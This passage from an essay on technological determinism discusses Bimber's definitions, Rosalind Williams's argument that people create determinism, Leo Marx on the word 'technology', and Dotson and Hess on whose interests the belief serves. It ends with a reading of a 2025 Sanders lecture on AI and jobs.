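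The Frailest Thing reports that Bimber also thinks a theory of history that met the nomological standard would be implausible, and that he wants scholars to stop using the language of determinism when they discuss technology's effects on society. The debates about norms and about unintended consequences would continue under more accurate names. Those names would be useful in practice because the problems call for different remedies. If laws fix the outcome, there is no remedy. If efficiency has displaced other values, people can argue for those values in politics. If effects are hard to foresee, people can run trials first and avoid irreversible commitments.

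Webster interviewed and surveyed 31 technology directors and instructional technology specialists in Virginia school districts, and found signs of all three of Bimber's accounts in their thinking. He summed up their dominant attitude as "Keep up with technology (or be left behind)". They also believed that technology is a tool to be chosen for a purpose, but this conflicted with the pressure to keep up, which sometimes led them to adopt technology for its own sake. The study is evidence of how these people think, not of what technology does to schools. It suggests that calling such people "determinists" would hide much of what they believe.

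### Is the definition too strict?

Dafoe objects that Bimber's definition leaves no room for human agency and therefore fits almost no serious author. Swer makes the same complaint. He accepts that the definition may be the clearest available, but says it gives scholars "an analytic tool that no one can use". In his view, Bimber has taken "determinism" from philosophy and classical mechanics, where it means that only one future is possible. Most writers on technology use "determine" in a looser, historical sense, to mean shape, limit or decide.

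Bimber can reply that a precise definition can be useful even when nothing satisfies it, as with "perpetual motion machine." If almost no serious author is a technological determinist in the strict sense, then historians who spend their time refuting technological determinism should know that they are attacking a position almost no serious author holds. The looser sense is too broad, because law, climate and religion also shape and limit societies. If shaping is enough, there are as many determinisms as there are important causes.

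This reply supports Bimber's distinctions better than it supports his advice about the word. Philosophers have no exclusive right to "determinism", and a term that historians have used loosely for decades can still be useful if each author explains it. Dafoe kept the term and used it for a family of claims that differ in how much autonomy and power over society they attribute to technology. Readers must then check what each author means, but the debate stays connected to the existing literature.

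Dafoe also argues that if technology had strong effects that nobody could foresee, the result would be hard determinism in practice. People would choose their machines, but the machines would in effect determine the kind of society they lived in, because nobody could take the social results into account when choosing. The Skolt Sámi, for example, could freely decide to buy snowmobiles without ever having the chance to decide about equality.

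The best reply available to Bimber is that people can still act once the effects appear. A village that notices growing inequality can share machines, tax the largest herds or restrict where people drive. If it can do these things but doesn't, its choices are part of the explanation. Dafoe's argument therefore works only if the effects are irreversible as well as strong and unforeseen. Some probably are. Families that have sold their herds may not be able to buy them back, and by the time a problem is obvious, the people who benefit from the new arrangement may be able to block change. In such cases the two positions differ little in practice, although another outcome was possible at the start.

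The definition has another weakness. Swer describes it as almost Laplacean, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe and its laws. But if the complete state of the universe fixes the future, it also fixes the history of farming, religion and music. Machines would be a necessary part of that history, but so would other things, such as soil. A universal determinist who thought technology only moderately important could then satisfy both of Swer's conditions. To exclude this person, Bimber needs the stronger claim in his quoted definition, that the state of technology and the laws of nature are enough by themselves to fix the future. That claim implies that two societies with the same machines would have the same future, even if one was a democracy and the other a military dictatorship,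 and it is hard to think of anyone who believes this.

### Heilbroner and the scale

Heilbroner uses nomological language. In his 1967 article he asks for the "laws of motion" of technology, and he states that a society's technology imposes "a determinate pattern of social relations" on it. He comes closest to Bimber's definition in a footnote on whether scientific knowledge itself has to grow in stages, which he calls "a very uncertain question". He thinks it developed in roughly the same order in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West. If it does have to grow in stages, nature would determine the order of discoveries, that order would determine the order of machines, and human preferences would have little influence on either.

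The rest of the article does not meet the test, because of limits Heilbroner himself sets. The start of his sequence depends on human will, and in his main case the market, which societies can regulate, drives it. The sequence also requires skills, specialised industries and capital, so it depends on far more than artefacts. Heilbroner leaves open whether capitalists or commissars will be in charge, so his theory does not specify a single future. The standard example of nomological determinism therefore fails both parts of Bimber's test, which supports Dafoe's and Swer's complaint that the category is nearly empty.

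Webster treats the nomological account as essentially hard determinism, and it belongs at that end of the editors' scale. It is even slightly stricter than hard determinism as Smith and Marx describe it, because it allows only one possible future, so a society cannot change even the timing of events. The normative and unintended consequences accounts have no fixed place on the scale. A normative claim might be that concern for efficiency has distorted the decisions of one transport ministry or, far more strongly, that it has taken over a whole civilisation, as Ellul came close to believing. Unintended consequences also range from students playing games in class to the end of an egalitarian way of life.

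The scale from hard to soft measures how much power a claim gives to technology, and Bimber's accounts distinguish kinds of power. A reader needs both to place an author. Ellul and Heilbroner are both near the hard end by the standards of this debate, but a historian would need different evidence to challenge each of them. Evidence that two industrial countries organised their factories differently would count against Heilbroner's claim, but not against Ellul's if managers in both countries cared only about efficiency.

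Bimber's test also rules out soft determinism. If social conditions can change the outcome, more than one future is possible, and the claim is not determinist in his sense. He returns to William James's view that the future is either fixed or not. Most of the book's contributors are somewhere in the middle of the editors' scale, and by Bimber's standard they are not determinists.

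## Rosalind Williams on determinism as a human creation

In her chapter "The Political and Feminist Dimensions of Technological Determinism", the historian Rosalind Williams asks where the belief in technological determinism comes from and who gains from it, whereas Bimber asks which claims deserve the name. Martin reports that she reduces determinism to "a three-word logical proposition", "Technology determines history", and questions each word.

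The first two are ambiguous, as Bimber and MacKenzie showed. Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, an essay on how that word came into use, gives a reason to question "history" too. In the seventeenth century, people spoke of progress in particular undertakings, such as making better telescopes. By the time of the American and French revolutions, they saw history itself as the steady growth of human knowledge of nature and power over it. Anyone who defines history that way needs little evidence that technology drives it, because technical power is already a large part of the definition. The claim is much stronger if history also includes religion, family life and law.

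Martin noted that Williams was the only contributor to mention gender, but neither his review nor The Frailest Thing's describes her feminist argument. In his 2010 essay, Leo Marx observes that the older term "mechanic arts" brought to mind men with dirty hands at workbenches, whereas "technology" suggests clean, educated, white male technicians watching dials in a control room. If people have this picture in mind, the claim that technology makes history credits a small group of men with making most of it. This is an inference from Marx's remark, not a report of Williams's argument.

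### The faith in progress

Williams traces the belief in technological determinism to Turgot and Condorcet, two writers of the French Enlightenment. According to The Frailest Thing's review, they expected civilisation to advance in step with science and technology, which is a weaker claim than that technology causes the advance. In Leo Marx's account, Turgot and Condorcet, like Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson, valued inventions mainly as a means to progress, which they measured by people's liberation from kings, aristocrats and churches. Franklin turned down a patent on his stove because he thought that people who benefit from others' inventions should be glad to offer their own.

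Leo Marx thinks this distinction was fading in America by the 1840s. His main example is a speech that Senator Daniel Webster gave in 1847 at the opening of a stretch of railway in New Hampshire. Webster called the era almost miraculous and treated the railway as progress itself rather than a means to a political end. His most influential constituents were factory owners, merchants and financiers. The merchants who founded the textile mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, worried about inhumane conditions in the factories, but they thought private charity would meet their obligations, since the machines would make everyone prosperous in the long run. Henry Thoreau, who was living at Walden Pond that year, dismissed modern inventions as "improved means to an unimproved end".

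The essays by Merritt Roe Smith and Michael L. Smith support Williams by showing how widely Americans shared this faith. In Assimakopoulos's summary of Merritt Roe Smith's account, the founders still saw machinery as a means, as Franklin did. The popular prints that both Smiths discuss date from Webster's century and are closer to his outlook. The Frailest Thing's review describes how the railway and the telegraph in these prints drive out darkness and push aside the people who resist. Leo Marx encountered the same story as a child, in a popular encyclopedia and in museum dioramas that presented civilisation as a series of inventions.

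This evidence shows that the belief was respectable and easy to sell, but it is weaker evidence of how firmly people held it. A politician opening a railway is bound to praise railways, and a family might have bought a print of a locomotive because they liked trains.

### "Not machines but people"

Williams concludes that "not machines but people create technological determinism". If determinism is only a belief, this is close to a truism, because machines have no beliefs. Michael L. Smith and Hughes both define it as a belief.

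The conclusion is more interesting if it applies to the situation the belief describes as well as to the belief itself. The Frailest Thing's review stresses that people acted on their faith in progress, whether or not it was true. Suppose a bank's managers are convinced that branches will inevitably disappear as customers move online. They close the branches and dismiss the staff, and customers who liked dealing with a person now have to use the website. The forecast comes true partly because the managers believed it.

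On this reading, some determinism remains. Technology does restrict what the bank's customers can do, but only because of earlier decisions, which people with enough power could reverse with some difficulty. On the editors' scale this is soft determinism, though Bimber would not call it determinism at all.

Williams later made a similar point in a 2002 text, where she says that people face "market determinism reified in a technological product" (quoted in Dotson, 2015, *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*). In other words, the pressure comes from the market, and people mistake it for a property of the device. This is close to the view of Heilbroner, who also treated the market as the mechanism.

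It also shows that people may have little freedom in what they create. A bank that kept all its branches might lose its customers to a cheaper rival. Managers who closed branches for this reason would be helping to create a situation that none of them could prevent alone.

### Who benefits from the belief

Williams follows Lewis Mumford and Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and dissident who became president, in asking whose interests the idea of determinism serves. Mumford is a surprising ally, because Merritt Roe Smith counts him among the leading determinists. But his theory that the first "machine" was the organised workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids suits Williams's argument well. If so, the machine's power belonged to the people who gave the orders. Leo Marx objects that a machine must have a physical device at its centre.

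Knowing who benefits from a belief is a good reason to check the evidence, and it may explain why a weak claim keeps circulating, but it cannot show that the belief is false. The owners of a railway profit when a town believes that the line will bring trade, and the line may well do so. To find out, a historian would have to compare towns that got a railway with similar towns that did not. Webster's constituents had an interest in his view of progress, but that does not settle whether the railway transformed the country.

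Conversely, even if determinism were false, it would not follow that anyone had spread it for gain. Dotson mentions some innocent reasons for believing it. One is that a simple story of technical advance is easier to grasp than the negotiations behind each invention.

### The word "technology"

Leo Marx partly blames language, both in his chapter for the book and in the 2010 essay. "Technology" entered English in the seventeenth century as a name for the study of the mechanic arts, and the founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still used it in a similar sense in 1861. Arnold Toynbee lectured on the Industrial Revolution in 1880–81 without using the word, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had no entry for it in 1911. Around 1900 a few American writers, including the economist Thorstein Veblen, adopted a German usage and applied the word to the mechanic arts themselves, but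 the public didn't use it this way until the 1930s.

In his account, people needed a new word because machines had become parts of large systems. Besides locomotives, a railway required track, stations, signals and a company with a great deal of capital. It also needed engineers and telegraphers who could keep it running day and night, and standard track gauges and time zones. Unlike "machinery," the word "technology" was vague enough to cover all this.

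Leo Marx thinks this vagueness is dangerous. People apply the word to the whole system but picture only the hardware, so a relation between people comes to look like a thing, which philosophers call reification. They then make the thing the subject of an active verb, as when they say that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and set off the migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. This statement leaves out the landowners who bought the machines and stopped hiring pickers. Marx concludes that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen."

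The word "technology" may have strengthened the belief, but by his own dates it cannot have created it. Thomas Carlyle announced an "Age of Machinery" in 1829 and Webster praised the railway in 1847, both long before the word had its modern meaning.

The argument from grammar is also weaker than it looks. People say that a drought ruined a farm without supposing that the drought intended to, and the cotton-picking machine can likewise be a cause of the migration without being an agent. Without such a machine to buy, many landowners would have gone on needing pickers. Leo Marx is right that a good history has to include the landowners, but the machine is still part of the explanation.

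### Systems that are hard to change

A reader of The Frailest Thing's review, signing as Doug, made a more serious objection. He said people feel powerless because large technical systems are nearly impossible to change, which is Hughes's point about momentum, and that their pessimism is therefore reasonable. He took Leo Marx to imply that such pessimism is a way of avoiding responsibility. The blog's author largely agreed, and pointed out that by Leo Marx's own account the new word named something real.

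Leo Marx's description of the car industry supports the objection. He includes assembly lines, dealers, repair shops and investors, then wonders whether to add road building, steel, glass, rubber and oil. He estimates that the industry once provided perhaps a sixth of American jobs. He compares measuring its impact on society to measuring the impact of the skeleton on the body. Commuters who can only get to work by car depend on the industry, whatever noun is used to describe it.

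This counts against Leo Marx more than against Williams. The car industry is hard to change, but people built it, so it is still a human creation. Dotson also quotes Williams as saying that even if scholars can refute the theory, "the experience of technological inevitability is convincing". She seems to accept that this experience has causes outside language.

The Frailest Thing's review makes another criticism that does apply to Williams, which is that the book's contributors tacitly assume people choose with full awareness. Some choices come from habit, and long use of earlier technologies may have formed that habit. Jacques Ellul would have gone further. Leo Marx complains that people now judge by efficiency and neglect morality, and another post on The Frailest Thing imagines Ellul replying that technology has bent society to its own logic. If that were right, technology would already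 have shaped the minds of the people who create determinism. A test of this idea would need to show that using one technology changes people's later decisions about other technologies, and the post offers no such evidence.

### Wyatt, Dotson and Hess on the belief in use

In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt discusses the persistence of the belief. She distinguishes four types of determinism, two of which bear directly on Williams's question about interests. People use justificatory determinism to defend a decision, as when an employer tells staff that automation leaves no choice but to cut jobs. Normative determinism, in Dotson's summary, is the wider separation of technology from political accountability, and it resembles Bimber's normative account. Wyatt objects that determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies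 we make and use", in a passage reproduced on STS Infrastructures (2019), a website for scholars in the field.

A researcher can study justificatory determinism without first deciding whether determinism is true, by recording who said there was no choice, who had to accept this, and what alternatives were available. An employer who said the firm had to automate might turn out to be right, if every competitor had already automated and the firm was about to fail.

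Dotson tries to explain how the belief affects politics. He calls it a "governing mentality", a set of mostly unexamined assumptions that shape what people think politics can do, such as the assumption that if something can be built, it ought to be. Like MacKenzie and Wajcman, he thinks the belief leads people to adapt to technology instead of shaping it. He adds that the belief is self-confirming, because technologies that governments leave alone do reshape society, and people take this as proof that nobody could have controlled them.

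Dotson argues that a narrow elite benefits, because nobody asks it to defend its choices. He takes an example from Shane Hamilton's research on American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, powerful people used the new term "agribusiness" to present large-scale industrial agriculture as the inevitable next stage. Dotson thinks this framing helped shift farm policy towards corporate subsidies. The example shows that the language of inevitability accompanied the policy, but not how much it added to the influence large companies already had.

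Dotson also discusses "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies should be free to introduce new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm. Its supporters are not determinists in the usual sense, since they emphasise that nobody can predict what inventors will produce. He thinks the political result is much the same, because the public still has to adapt. If so, the people who benefit from determinism could keep those benefits without it, and refuting it might do very little to change who makes the decisions.

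Hess, replying to Dotson, agrees with much of this but warns against "culturalism", the study of beliefs in isolation from social structure and organised action. He argues that permissionless innovation belongs to a free-market ideology that large corporations and conservative donors deliberately promoted through think tanks, public relations firms and media outlets. He says social movements need allies among small businesses, trade unions and technology firms to defeat opponents as strong as the fossil-fuel companies. Dotson had anticipated this kind of economic objection and answered that market forces decide outcomes only as far as people let them. Both may be right, but Hess comes closer to answering Williams's question of whom the belief serves, because he names organisations that spread a belief of this kind and explains how they did it.

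As one remedy, Dotson suggests telling stories in which the public gains more and more control over technology, "even if not totally empirically correct", because psychologists have found that correcting misinformation with facts often fails. Such a story might help democracy and still be false, just as a belief that helps technology companies might be true. It could also backfire when people discovered how hard technology is to control. His other suggestion, that communities practise assessing technologies on a small scale, avoids this problem because participants would learn from experience what they can change. He mentions the Amish, who treat technical change as something under their control.

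Recent warnings about AI show that people can also use determinist language against powerful interests. In May 2026 the historian G. Pascal Zachary, writing in Technology and Society, examined a video lecture on AI and the working class that US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Sanders said that everybody agrees AI will transform the country, and warned that it could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years. Zachary calls the view of AI at the start of the lecture "wholly deterministic", because Sanders treats AI as a force acting on society from outside. But Zachary reports that Sanders does not think the outcome is inevitable. Sanders wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund national health care. This position is much nearer to soft determinism as the editors define it. Sanders also wants to stop AI from merely enriching "a small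 number of multi-billionaires", so he is using determinist language to criticize the elite, whereas Dotson expects such language to protect them.
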